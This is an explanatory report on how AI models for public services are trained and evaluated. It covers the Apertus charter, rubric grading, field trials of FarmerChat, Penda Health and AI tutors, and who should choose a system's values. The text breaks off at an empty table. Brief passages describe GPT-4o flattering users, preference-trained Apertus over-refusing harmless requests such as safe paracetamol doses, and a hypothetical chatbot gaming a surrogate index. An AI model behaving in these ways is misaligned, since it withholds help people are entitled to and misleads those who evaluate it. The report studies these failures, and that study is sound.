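The project released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. The Swiss AI Charter is now called the Apertus Charter, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally. The charter's text apparently did not change, since the October technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), cites the first version's report as the source of the charter.

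The method changed a great deal. The builders replaced both the quantile loss and the Skywork reward model.

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| General quality scored by | Skywork reward model, built on Llama | Two Qwen models |
| Training method | Quantile reward | Direct preference optimisation (DPO) |
| Charter applied to | 72,698 controversial prompts | 8,354 safety prompts, smaller model only |
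| Charter judge | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Judge's output | A score or ranking | Written criticism |

This stage uses DPO, the method that Kim and colleagues adapted for ARMMAN's rewards. In its main version, Apertus generates 8 or 12 answers to a prompt, a Qwen model scores them for helpfulness, and the best and worst become a training pair. An earlier step, used only for the larger model, also had a judge score truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team dropped those three scores because all four were highly correlated. Dropping them saves computing time, but a judge that can't distinguish a confident error from a correct answer would also give correlated scores for helpfulness and truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the smaller Apertus scored 56.2 per cent, against 56.6 for its predecessor, while its score on a test of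 chat quality rose from 12.5 to 47.2. The larger model's TruthfulQA score rose from 61.9 to 67.0.

The charter is used afterwards, in a short separate stage. Suppose someone asks how to confront a neighbour who may be violent, and Apertus writes an answer. A Qwen model uses the charter to criticise the answer, perhaps for not mentioning the police. The program then gives Apertus the question again with the criticism attached, and recalculates how likely Apertus would be to write each word of its original answer. Words that conflict with the criticism become less likely. Training moves Apertus towards these new probabilities when it is given the question alone, so that it answers as if someone had already corrected it.

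Written criticism could make the charter's influence easier to inspect than a number alone did. But the prompts now come from a collection about safety, while the first version applied the charter to moral and political controversy in general. Xu and colleagues tried other prompts, including a set of conversations about values, and found that the safety prompts aligned the model best with the charter.

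The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. Self-criticism followed the charter more closely than Qwen's criticism did, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.4, and would have removed one source of inherited preferences. But it reduced mathematics performance by about 3 per cent, so the team chose Qwen. That may be the right choice for a general model, but it gives up some adherence to the charter for better mathematics, and a Swiss citizen might have chosen differently.

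The larger model skipped the charter stage altogether. In trials the stage seemed to damage its mathematics, and only after the release did the team trace the damage to a mismatch in how two training runs were set up. The builders' own benchmark of agreement with the charter gives these scores after each stage:

| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 33.4 | 41.7 |
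| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| DPO | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Charter stage | 66.7 | – |

DPO, in which the judges scored general qualities such as helpfulness, raised the smaller model's score more than twice as much as the charter stage did. The larger model ended with a higher score without a charter stage. The charter may mostly require what a good general assistant does anyway, as the list of articles suggests. The benchmark may also reward the same polished style as the helpfulness judge. The team consulted this benchmark while developing the models, and none of the six benchmarks it held back concerns values or safety. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how the models handle questions on which Swiss people disagree.

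Training for preferences also made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On a health line, such a model could refuse to tell a mother how much paracetamol is safe.

### People as graders, and adapted models

Poland's PLLuM, a family of models funded by the country's digital ministry, relied more on people. In *PLLuM*, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) describe about 77,000 custom instructions and a preference collection of about 100,000 items. For the preference collection, a demographically varied team of annotators graded several models' answers to prompts in Polish. This gives Polish speakers a direct say in the model's training target, but some outside influence remains because models wrote the answers and annotators can only choose among them. The collection is also far smaller than Skywork's 26 million pairs. A public project could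 combine the two approaches by using an existing reward model for arithmetic and spelling and reserving its annotators for questions on which the country has its own view.

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted existing models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages. It also reports at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus and more than a hundred derivative versions. Developers who adapt the finished chat model, rather than the version before preference training, inherit the preferences it learned from Qwen, Skywork and the Swiss charter.

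In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to Lumo, its privacy-focused assistant. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that users can choose to send anonymised feedback on the model's answers, which will give the researchers feedback from real use for the first time. This could reveal failures that no AI judge noticed. But as a training target, it would have the same weakness as the thumbs-up button that helped to make GPT-4o flatter people. People who choose a privacy-focused assistant and volunteer feedback may also not resemble the Swiss public.

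### What a deployer of a rented model controls

Few charities or agencies will train a model from scratch. Most rent a commercial one, whose developer has already chosen the reward model, the graders and the rules about refusals, usually without publishing them. The deployer can adjust the model's behavior through the prompt, the documents it supplies, fine-tuning and the contract.

The system prompt is the cheapest of these and can have a large effect, as it did for GPT Tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial. Apertus's builders also recommend a prompt that includes a summary of the charter. The copy in LM Studio's *apertus v1.5* includes an instruction to answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. But a prompt can't guarantee how a model will behave. A model may follow an instruction in 97 of 100 conversations and fail to follow it in the other three, and the deployer can find those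 failures only by testing.

Supplying the model with documents, as the European Broadcasting Union does with its members' news stories, gives the deployer more control over facts. A health agency can correct an answer by replacing a leaflet, without retraining the model. But someone has to keep the leaflets current, and the model can still fill gaps in them with something it learned elsewhere.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and Digital Green has used fine-tuning for FarmerChat. A few hundred answers by experienced midwives can teach a model when to ask another question and when to send a woman to hospital, judgments that are hard to put into a prompt. Fine-tuning is the closest that a deployer renting a model comes to choosing a training target. It adjusts the provider's training without replacing it, and the deployer may have to repeat it when the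 provider retires the model.

The contract determines whether any of this lasts. If the provider can change the model without notice, an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter people could reach a charity's callers before its staff have tried it. A deployer should ask for a fixed version, notice before that version is withdrawn, time to test the replacement, and access to its own conversation records. An open model that runs on the deployer's own machines changes only when the deployer changes it, but it may still need updates. Swiss AI's model documentation, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, advises users to install new versions every six months so that requests to delete personal data take effect.

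### Expert rubrics

To choose between two prompts or two providers, the deployer needs its own definition of a good answer. A charter is usually too general for this, so specialists can write a rubric, which lists specific things an answer to a particular question should or should not contain and assigns points to each.

Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant tells a health line that she has a severe headache and blurred vision, which can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure. Midwives might write this rubric:

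| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to go to hospital now | +10 |
| Explains that her blood pressure may be dangerous | +5 |
| Uses plain words that she can follow on the phone | +3 |
| Suggests waiting until tomorrow | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the 18 positive points available. An answer that plainly tells her to go to hospital without explaining why gets 13 out of 18, or 72 per cent. One that explains the danger well but suggests seeing the midwife in the morning gets 5 + 3 − 8 = 0. A grader asked for one overall mark might have preferred the second answer because it is more informative. An AI model can check the criteria one by one, and the deployer can use the total to compare prompts or as a reward in fine-tuning.

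The best-known example is HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the model GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets.

To check this grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met a smaller set of shared criteria, and compared the physicians with one another and with GPT-4.1. On a scale where guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect agreement gets 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. It did better than the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven areas. The result supports using an AI model for this narrow grading task, though OpenAI was testing its own model on its own benchmark. It also means that physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a written criterion,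 so if a charity's new prompt raises its score from 71 to 73 per cent, that is weak evidence of improvement.

Physicians can also disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric, and checking the grader doesn't measure that disagreement. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, and OpenAI validated only 34 shared ones by consensus among several physicians. The points are value judgements too, like the weights in a QALY. Changing the −8 in the midwives' rubric to −2 would raise the dangerous answer's score from 0 to 33 per cent.

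Training on a rubric can reward a model for listing every possible warning sign, even if a frightened caller stops listening before the advice to go to the hospital. Physicians who wrote answers for HealthBench without AI help scored well below the best models, but they also wrote much shorter answers. The gap probably reflects both real omissions and a scoring system that rewards completeness. A deployer can subtract points for length, or have midwives listen to the highest-scoring answers before the model is trained on them.

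A small organisation can use two midwives instead of 262 physicians. If each midwife spends half an hour per question on 100 real questions, the work will take 100 hours in total. They should write their criteria separately before comparing them. Some differences will be oversights that one of them can fix. Others will need a decision from the charity, for example if one midwife would send a woman to hospital that night and the other knows that the only transport is a three-hour motorcycle ride.

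## How can success be measured when nothing is sold?

The midwives' rubric lets a charity choose between two prompts, but a higher score doesn't show that the women who call are any healthier. A company would check whether its customers renew. A charity with no sales can instead use the four levels of evaluation in the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (Center for Global Development and partners, 2026).

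### Four levels

| Level | Question | Method | A failure that only this level would identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Are the answers good? | Score them against experts' answers to a fixed set of realistic questions | The assistant recommends a banned pesticide that works well |
| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Log where they drop out, and give random groups different versions | Farmers give up at the registration form, so no survey of users reaches them |
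| User | Do people think or act differently? | Combine logs with surveys and interviews | Farmers return every week but change nothing on the farm |
| Impact | Are lives better than they would have been without it? | Compare with people who lack the service, ideally in a randomised trial | Farmers follow the advice but would have learned the same from a neighbour |

The Playbook sets a minimum for each level. For the model, a team needs 30 to 50 test questions. For the product, the team needs a record of who used it once and who came back. For users, the team needs at least one measure of behaviour, a short survey and some outside check that these reflect real life. An impact evaluation needs a comparison group and enough people to detect the effect that matters. A small charity can probably manage everything except the impact evaluation, which usually takes outside researchers and a grant.

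Measuring one level doesn't replace measuring the others. If a trial finds no effect, evaluators still don't know whether the advice was wrong, farmers never opened the app, or they ignored what they read. Good results for the model, product and users don't guarantee a benefit either, partly because the benefit can depend on other people. *Bringing implementation science to AI*, by the research organisation IDinsight, gives the example of software that helps midwives identify high-risk pregnancies. The midwives may refer every high-risk patient to a hospital that has no room for them. IDinsight therefore recommends a "process evaluation" before any trial, to check whether everyone the plan relies on is doing their part.

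### FarmerChat at each level

Digital Green's FarmerChat answers questions about crops and livestock by text, voice and photo, and serves about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, follows it through all four levels.

To test the model, agricultural experts correct AI answers to farmers' real questions. A series of prompts then splits the corrected answers into single facts, such as a dose of urea per hectare and the day to apply it. Recall is the share of these facts that a model's answer contains. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a small OpenAI model raised recall from 26.2 to 50.3 per cent on crops and questions from Bihar, India. The researchers controlled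 what changed between the two models, so the gain can be attributed to fine-tuning, but it was measured only on a benchmark. The experiment tested what a model could recall without documents, whereas the live service looks up documents before it answers.

Even after fine-tuning, the model left out half of what the experts thought a farmer needed. Recall also doesn't measure errors the model adds. Those errors lower precision, the share of the model's statements that match the experts' facts. F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it rose from 37.2 to 51.8 per cent. If Singh and colleagues calculated F1 from average recall and precision, precision must have fallen from about 64 to 53 per cent. Some of the unmatched statements may be true but missing from the experts' list, but a deployer should have someone check any pesticide doses among them.

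At the product level, removing a lengthy registration form raised the share of people who completed sign-up by 21 per cent. The Center for Global Development doesn't say whether Digital Green assigned the shorter form at random, though a shorter form would very plausibly lead more people to finish. The evidence on data charges is weaker. When one telephone company let farmers use FarmerChat without paying for data, queries rose by 31 per cent, but this is reported only as an association. The start of a planting season or publicity for the offer could have produced some of the increase.

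About seven in ten Kenyan users reported acting on FarmerChat's advice, which matches the figure in 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of 450 users. The survey firm also tried a stricter test. Interviewers reminded each farmer of a recent question, without knowing how FarmerChat had answered it, and asked what the farmer had done. Analysts then compared the farmers' actions with the advice. In one mismatch, a farmer advised to rear black soldier flies had bought pesticide. Some 66 per cent of farmers had taken some action, 49 per cent had done something that at least partly matched the advice, and only about a quarter had followed it fully.

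This is a much better measure than asking whether people found the app useful, and other charities could copy it. It still has no comparison group, so it can't show how many farmers would have done the same without FarmerChat. Half of the farmers had been to a university or polytechnic, so they are a poor guide to smallholders in general. Among those who had not applied any advice, 19 per cent gave lack of money as a reason. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer in this position, who receives a correct diagnosis of fall armyworm but can't afford the recommended spray. The model would score well on her question, and the log would record her query as satisfied.

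Digital Green has impact trials under way with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux. One of these, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), assigns 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, in equal numbers to receive FarmerChat, a motivational video, both or neither. Assigning whole villages is sensible because farmers share the advice with their neighbours. In a survey by 60 Decibels, 79 per cent of farmers had recently passed FarmerChat's advice on to others. The trial runs for two growing seasons and ends in March 2027, and the registry lists it as ongoing. Its primary outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and practices, and their ability to make decisions. Harvests and income are secondary outcomes, so even this trial mainly measures changes in users.

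### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they typed and show a green, yellow or red signal, with red for possible safety problems. Penda earns income from care, but patients never see the tool, so its income is a poor measure of whether the tool works.

Early results were encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. When GPT-4.1 graded visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22 per cent, so relying on an AI grader would have made the tool look better. Every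 clinician who had the tool and answered a survey thought it improved their care. On follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers from outside Penda then led a randomised trial. Three Penda employees were co-authors, and two of them, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in the company. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present, to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing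 which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 per cent). The AI group's failure rate was slightly higher, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, its odds of failure were 23 per cent lower. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment was reasonable because the trial randomised clinicians, and the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients and 9 per cent of the other group's. With or without the adjustment, the trial did not establish a benefit, and it makes a very large one unlikely.

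Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and found that the odds that the clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70 per cent higher with AI Consult. The University of Birmingham reported this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the experts may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. The trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs or managed high blood pressure. Korom and colleagues also counted errors from the notes, so their result has the same weakness.

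The tool could also have given good advice without improving patients' health. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the tool's advice as entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent and partly in 57 per cent, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Most patients had minor illnesses and recovered anyway, so there was little to improve within two weeks.

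A short trial can miss large benefits to a few people. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a Nairobi clinician who heard a heart murmur in an infant and credits AI Consult with her decision to refer him. A specialist confirmed a heart problem. She says that without the tool she would have sent him home, where he might have seemed well for months. Her account doesn't show how often this happens, and the trial was too small to measure it.

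### Tutors in Ghana and Nigeria

Trials of AI tutors have produced larger effects, though their designs make the results less certain. Henkel (2024) reports an eight-month trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor used through WhatsApp, with about 1,000 pupils at 11 schools in Ghana. Pupils in one group of schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week and improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the rest (p < 0.001).

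Pupils used Rori in addition to their ordinary lessons, so they spent an extra hour a week on mathematics. Some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than from Rori. A comparison group that spent an extra hour on textbook exercises would have separated the two effects and helped the school decide whether it needed the AI.

Eleven schools is also a small sample. Pupils at one school share teachers and timetables, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 pupils from different schools. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in their progress that lies between schools. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is about 10, and 1,000 pupils provide only as much information as about 100 independently sampled ones. The confidence interval would then run from roughly zero to 0.75.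 The published p-value is convincing only if the schools differed very little. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, which gives a smaller sample of 637, adds that a quarter of the pupils dropped out. If those who struggled with Rori were more likely to leave, the remaining pupils would look better than the whole group. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a larger trial to test whether the gains hold in different kinds of school.

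In Nigeria, a randomised trial gave secondary pupils six weeks of English practice with Microsoft's Copilot. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that they gained about 0.3 standard deviations, which it equates to nearly two years of typical learning. That comparison reflects how slowly pupils typically learn as much as it reflects the tutor's effect. A gain of 0.3 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the comparison group had less chance to pick up, and the gain in English alone was 0.23. The report also notes that pupils who attended more days learned more, but this is weaker evidence than the main comparison because keen pupils attend more and might have learned more anyway.

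Trials can also help people decide whether to expand a deployment. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, describes a trial of Letrus, a platform that gives pupils feedback on their essays, in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Pupils who received the feedback wrote more and did better on a national writing test. The state then extended Letrus to all its schools.

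### How many people a trial needs

Small effects and rare events require large trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in some share of people from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about this many:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 to 1 per cent, which takes about 2,300 patients per group. Allowing for a design effect of 1.5 and the loss of a tenth of the patients brought the total to about 7,700, and they aimed for 9,000. Their best estimate of the actual effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which would have taken about 36,000 patients in total to detect.

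An effect of that size could still be worth having. The model cost $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so if it did prevent five failures, each would cost $8 in computing. Staff time and software would add to this, but a cheap tool can be good value even when its effect is too small for an affordable trial to detect. Such a trial could not distinguish that tool from a useless one. The researchers considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospital admissions, but dropped the idea because it might have needed more than 100,000 patients.

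The effect of farm advice is even harder to measure, because advice changes harvests much less than it changes what farmers do. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* combines six experiments in which farmers in East Africa were sent text messages. The messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22, with a confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.29. If 30 per cent of farmers would have followed it anyway, that raises the share to about 34 per cent. If following it increases a farmer's harvest by 20 per cent, the average harvest rises by only about 0.9 per cent, which is hard to detect because harvests vary widely between farms. The table assumes a standard deviation of 60 per cent of the average harvest, a design effect of 1.4 and $30 for each household interview.

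| What the trial should detect | Households | Cost of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 4 more farmers in 100 follow the advice | about 5,000 | $150,000 |
| The average harvest rises by 0.9 per cent | about 200,000 | $6 million |

On the same assumptions, a trial with 3,000 households, like the one in Nakuru, could reliably detect a rise of about six percentage points in the share of farmers who follow advice, or of about 7 per cent in harvests. A chatbot that answers questions may well persuade more farmers than a text message does. If it doesn't, the trial could miss a small benefit from FarmerChat.

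Cost also determines how large an effect a deployer needs. Pethe reports that Digital Green's earlier video programme spent about $3.50 for each farmer who changed a practice, compared with about $35 for older methods. If a chatbot changes the practice of four users in 100, it must cost no more than about 14 cents per user to be as cost-effective as the videos.

A charity that can't afford 200,000 interviews can measure whether farmers follow the advice and rely on agronomists' field experiments to estimate how the advice affects yields. This is usually the sensible choice, but it assumes that a practice works as well on a poor farmer's plot as it did in the experiment.

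### When the model changes before the trial ends

The Penda trial tested the version of GPT-4o available in May 2025. OpenAI had released stronger models by the time enrolment ended, and the results appeared a year later, so Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for that time. The FarmerChat trial will have taken 19 months, and Digital Green can hardly leave known errors in the service that long.

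Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organisations with this problem and found that most track early indicators of impact. The indicators vary a good deal in quality. Pinky Promise, a women's health service in India, tracks whether patients take their medicine and whether their symptoms go away, which is close to what patients want. Adalat AI, which builds software for courts, treats higher productivity as a proxy for justice, although a court can decide cases quickly and still be unjust.

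An old trial can still be useful after the model improves, depending on which step failed. If clinicians ignored good advice from GPT-4o, they may also ignore slightly better advice from its successor, and Penda would learn more by changing how the alerts appear. If GPT-4o's advice was bad, Penda could learn very little from the trial about a newer model.

A team can evaluate its model in stages and pay for a trial only after cheaper tests have gone well. Abrol and colleagues advise funders to see evidence about the model before they demand an impact study, which avoids spending a grant on a chatbot that gives wrong doses. The order can vary, and Fuletra and You found teams that started with whatever worried them most. Cliniva, a women's health provider, took a rough prototype straight to users to see whether they wanted it. A medical emergency line should not do that, since its first wrong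 answer could kill someone. Teams can also use staging as a reason never to run the trial. AI Consult had good early results with its model, its clinicians and their notes, but only the trial showed how little of this had benefited patients.

Another answer is to make randomisation a permanent part of the service. Suppose 10,000 farmers register each month. The deployer could give 4,500 the current version and 4,500 a new one, and ask 1,000 to wait until next season. Comparing the two versions shows which is better, and comparing farmers who have the service with those waiting shows whether it is better than nothing. After a year the waiting group would number 12,000, and the second comparison would measure the benefit of a service that keeps improving, which is what the funder is paying for. To evaluate one particular version, a team has to freeze it or at least record which version each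 person used, as the Playbook recommends.

Making people wait is easy to justify when the service can't take everyone at once or nobody knows whether it helps, but hard to justify once there is good evidence that it saves lives. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* announces software called Evidential that automates such experiments for charities.

Two versions of a service usually differ less from each other than either does from no service, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. So few deployers will be able to compare versions by their effects on harvests or health. They will be tempted to compare usage instead, which would have led them to choose the wrong version of ChatGPT for the analytics students described earlier.

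### Predicting the harvest from early signs

A surrogate index is meant to measure success better than usage does, without waiting for the long-run outcome. The Playbook says that no single early measure reliably predicts long-run outcomes, and suggests combining several with a method that the economist Susan Athey and colleagues published. Researchers take older records that contain both the early measures and the eventual outcome, and estimate a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures. They then apply the formula to a new trial that has only the early measures.

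Suppose records from past seasons give this formula for a farmer's maize harvest, in bags:

predicted harvest = 10 + 2*k* + 3*t*

Here *k* is 1 if the farmer knows the right dose of fertiliser, and *t* is 1 if she applied it on time. In a new trial, a chatbot raises the share of farmers who know the dose from 30 to 50 per cent and the share who apply it on time from 40 to 50 per cent. The predicted gain is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 bags per farmer, which the researchers can calculate months before the harvest.

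The prediction is right only if the chatbot affects the harvest entirely through *k* and *t*, so that farmers with the same knowledge and timing have equal harvests on average with or without it. This fails if farmers with the chatbot stop talking to the local extension officer, who would have noticed a disease in the field. The relationship from past seasons must also be causal and still hold. If the farmers who applied fertiliser on time in those seasons were also the ones who could afford better seed, part of the 3 bags came from the seed, which a chatbot's reminder won't provide. Officials scored American job centres on early wages, a surrogate nobody had tested, and it predicted the programme's impact poorly.

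Optimisation can break an assumption that used to hold. Suppose the developers now reward the chatbot for raising the index. Applying fertiliser on time is difficult because the farmer has to buy it, but any farmer with a phone can memorise the recommended dose. The chatbot learns to repeat the dose in every conversation until 95 per cent of farmers can recite it. The index then predicts a gain of 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 bags, almost twice as much as before, but farmers who can't buy fertiliser harvest the same amount as they would have otherwise. In the old records, farmers who knew the dose tended to have fertiliser. Training the chatbot on the index breaks that connection, and the change would not be visible in the early data.

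The same problem arises in a milder form when a team chooses among versions. If it tests 50 chatbots and keeps the one with the highest index, it will tend to pick one that was lucky or that exploits a weakness in the formula. Some measures are easier to inflate than others. If *t* comes from farmers' own reports, a chatbot can raise it by congratulating them on their timing, whereas a photograph of the field would be harder to influence.

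The deployer can guard against this by keeping the index out of training, using it only to decide which versions deserve a proper trial, and following some randomly chosen farmers until the harvest each year. Exposing a false prediction as large as 1.3 bags is fairly cheap. On the assumptions used earlier, it would take about 1,300 households and cost some $40,000 in interviews.

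## Whose values should the system follow, and who may decide?

Bharati's developers could not work out from even a perfect harvest forecast whether to favour high yields or safe ones. Somebody has to choose, and in a public service several groups can claim the right to do so.

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about what a system should advise. Suppose a healthy woman expecting her first baby asks a publicly funded health line whether to give birth at home. The Birthplace in England study (2011) followed about 64,000 low-risk births. Among first-time mothers, babies had serious problems in 9.3 of every 1,000 planned home births and 5.3 of every 1,000 births planned for a hospital unit run by doctors. Women who planned a home birth were much less likely to have a caesarean. The line could recommend the hospital, or it could give her the figures and recommend nothing.

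### Principles that opponents could accept

The philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that they can do this without waiting for anyone to discover the correct morality. He discussed three ways of finding such principles. Developers can start from values that most traditions share, such as human rights. They can use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and ask which rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Or they can combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

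Each method only partly settles the home birth case. Shared values forbid the line from lying to the caller or threatening her, but they don't determine how firmly it should advise her. A person behind the veil might turn out to be the mother or the baby, so she would take both risks seriously, but how many caesareans she would accept to spare one baby depends on how cautious she is. A vote would produce an answer, though a different voting rule might produce another, just as the choice of welfare rule changed which mothers would get calls. Gabriel's standard does rule out the common defence that a minister's or a foundation's conviction is enough to justify an answer.

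Voting and training on graders' choices both treat values as preferences to be added up. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people often form a preference only when somebody asks, and that a ranking of two answers doesn't record the reasons behind it. They propose aligning a system with the standards of its role, and having everyone with a stake in that role negotiate those standards. For example, a good midwife checks for warning signs, explains the risks and respects the woman's decision, whether or not callers would rate her highly for it.

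This approach suits a public service well, because many of its roles already have written standards. It also explains what went wrong when GPT-4o learned to flatter people: users' approval didn't capture what an adviser should do. But somebody must still decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. Existing standards also come largely from the professions, which have their own interests to protect.

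### Who has a claim?

An elected government has the broadest claim to decide. Voters can remove it, and it has to weigh pregnant women's needs against everyone else's. But an election settles hundreds of matters at once, and hardly anybody votes based on how a health line words its answers. Ministers also care how a system answers questions about their own record.

Midwives and doctors know what tends to happen after each kind of birth, and a professional body can discipline them for bad advice. But their training doesn't cover how to weigh an operation on one person against a small risk to another. A hospital doctor may also give extra weight to the disasters she would be blamed for.

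The caller has to live with the result, and she knows things no midwife knows, such as how much hospitals frighten her. These are strong reasons to let her decide about her own care, but weaker reasons to let callers' ratings shape the answers, because a woman can't mark down an answer for omitting a risk she has never heard of.

Callers' babies and women without phones will never use the charity's phone line. Their interests may have the strongest claim to guide the system, since the mission exists partly for them, but someone else has to make that claim on their behalf. This is usually the charity's own staff, who could present almost any preference of theirs as the baby's interest.

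Members of a randomly chosen citizens' panel don't work in maternity care or have to win an election. With a few days and a good briefing, they can think harder about one question than most voters ever will. But nobody elected them, and whoever writes the briefing strongly influences their conclusions.

Funders risk their money, and they may be the only people able to demand a trial when everyone else is content with usage figures. But a foundation in Seattle doesn't have to live with the consequences of a wrong answer in Bihar, and the people who do have no power to remove the foundation.

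### What 163 Swiss residents agreed to

Several projects have asked members of the public what an AI system should value. The builders of Apertus wrote its charter themselves and then surveyed Swiss residents about it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 people through a laboratory at ETH Zurich and through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each respondent read the charter's 11 articles in random order and rated how far chatbots should follow each one, from "always" to "always not".

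On average, 71.8 per cent of respondents chose "always" and 19 per cent "usually", so about 91 per cent agreed when neutral answers are included in the total. The reported average agreement is 97.3 per cent, which excludes neutral answers, but the 11 published rates average 96.4 per cent. Preventing harm had the most "always" answers, at 91.3 per cent. The article that stops the system from giving licensed professional advice had the lowest agreement, at 92.6 per cent. The number of respondents is unclear. About 88 per cent passed an attention check, which would leave 143 people, but the gaps between the published percentages fit a sample of about 185.

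A larger sample would not have made the result much more informative, because few people anywhere would oppose clear, accurate and useful answers. The researchers offered no rival charter and no case in which following one article meant breaking another, so respondents could approve of everything without having to choose. The same 163 people might have rated a charter written in Texas or Singapore similarly, and without that comparison the survey can't support the researchers' conclusion that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

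The articles also combine widely accepted points with disputed ones. Article 7 requires neutral information, which nearly everyone wants, but it also requires the system to prefer local and decentralised solutions and to encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Someone who thinks climate policy needs an abrupt shift has good reason to reject that last clause, but respondents could give only one answer for all eight clauses. Of those with an opinion, 94.9 per cent approved of the article.

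A second task came closer to a real choice by asking respondents to rank the articles. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and preventing harm and human agency also ranked high. Among the lowest were collective decision-making, the most distinctively Swiss article, and resolving value conflicts, the article that matters most when the others conflict. Respondents may have found a procedural rule less appealing than a promise of safety. Even so, the survey gives the builders little guidance on conflicts, and the AI judge that applied the charter in training did not receive the ranking.

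The survey shows that the charter contains nothing most respondents found offensive, which is worth checking before training. The researchers planned to open the text to wider public revision, but they apparently kept it unchanged for Apertus 1.5.

### Letting the public write the principles

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project went further in 2023 by having members of the public propose the principles. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, a program for large online consultations. Anthropic then trained one small model on the resulting "public constitution" and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

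Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, then favours statements that every group supports. In simplified form, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so a group of 200 members carries as much weight as a group of 800.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
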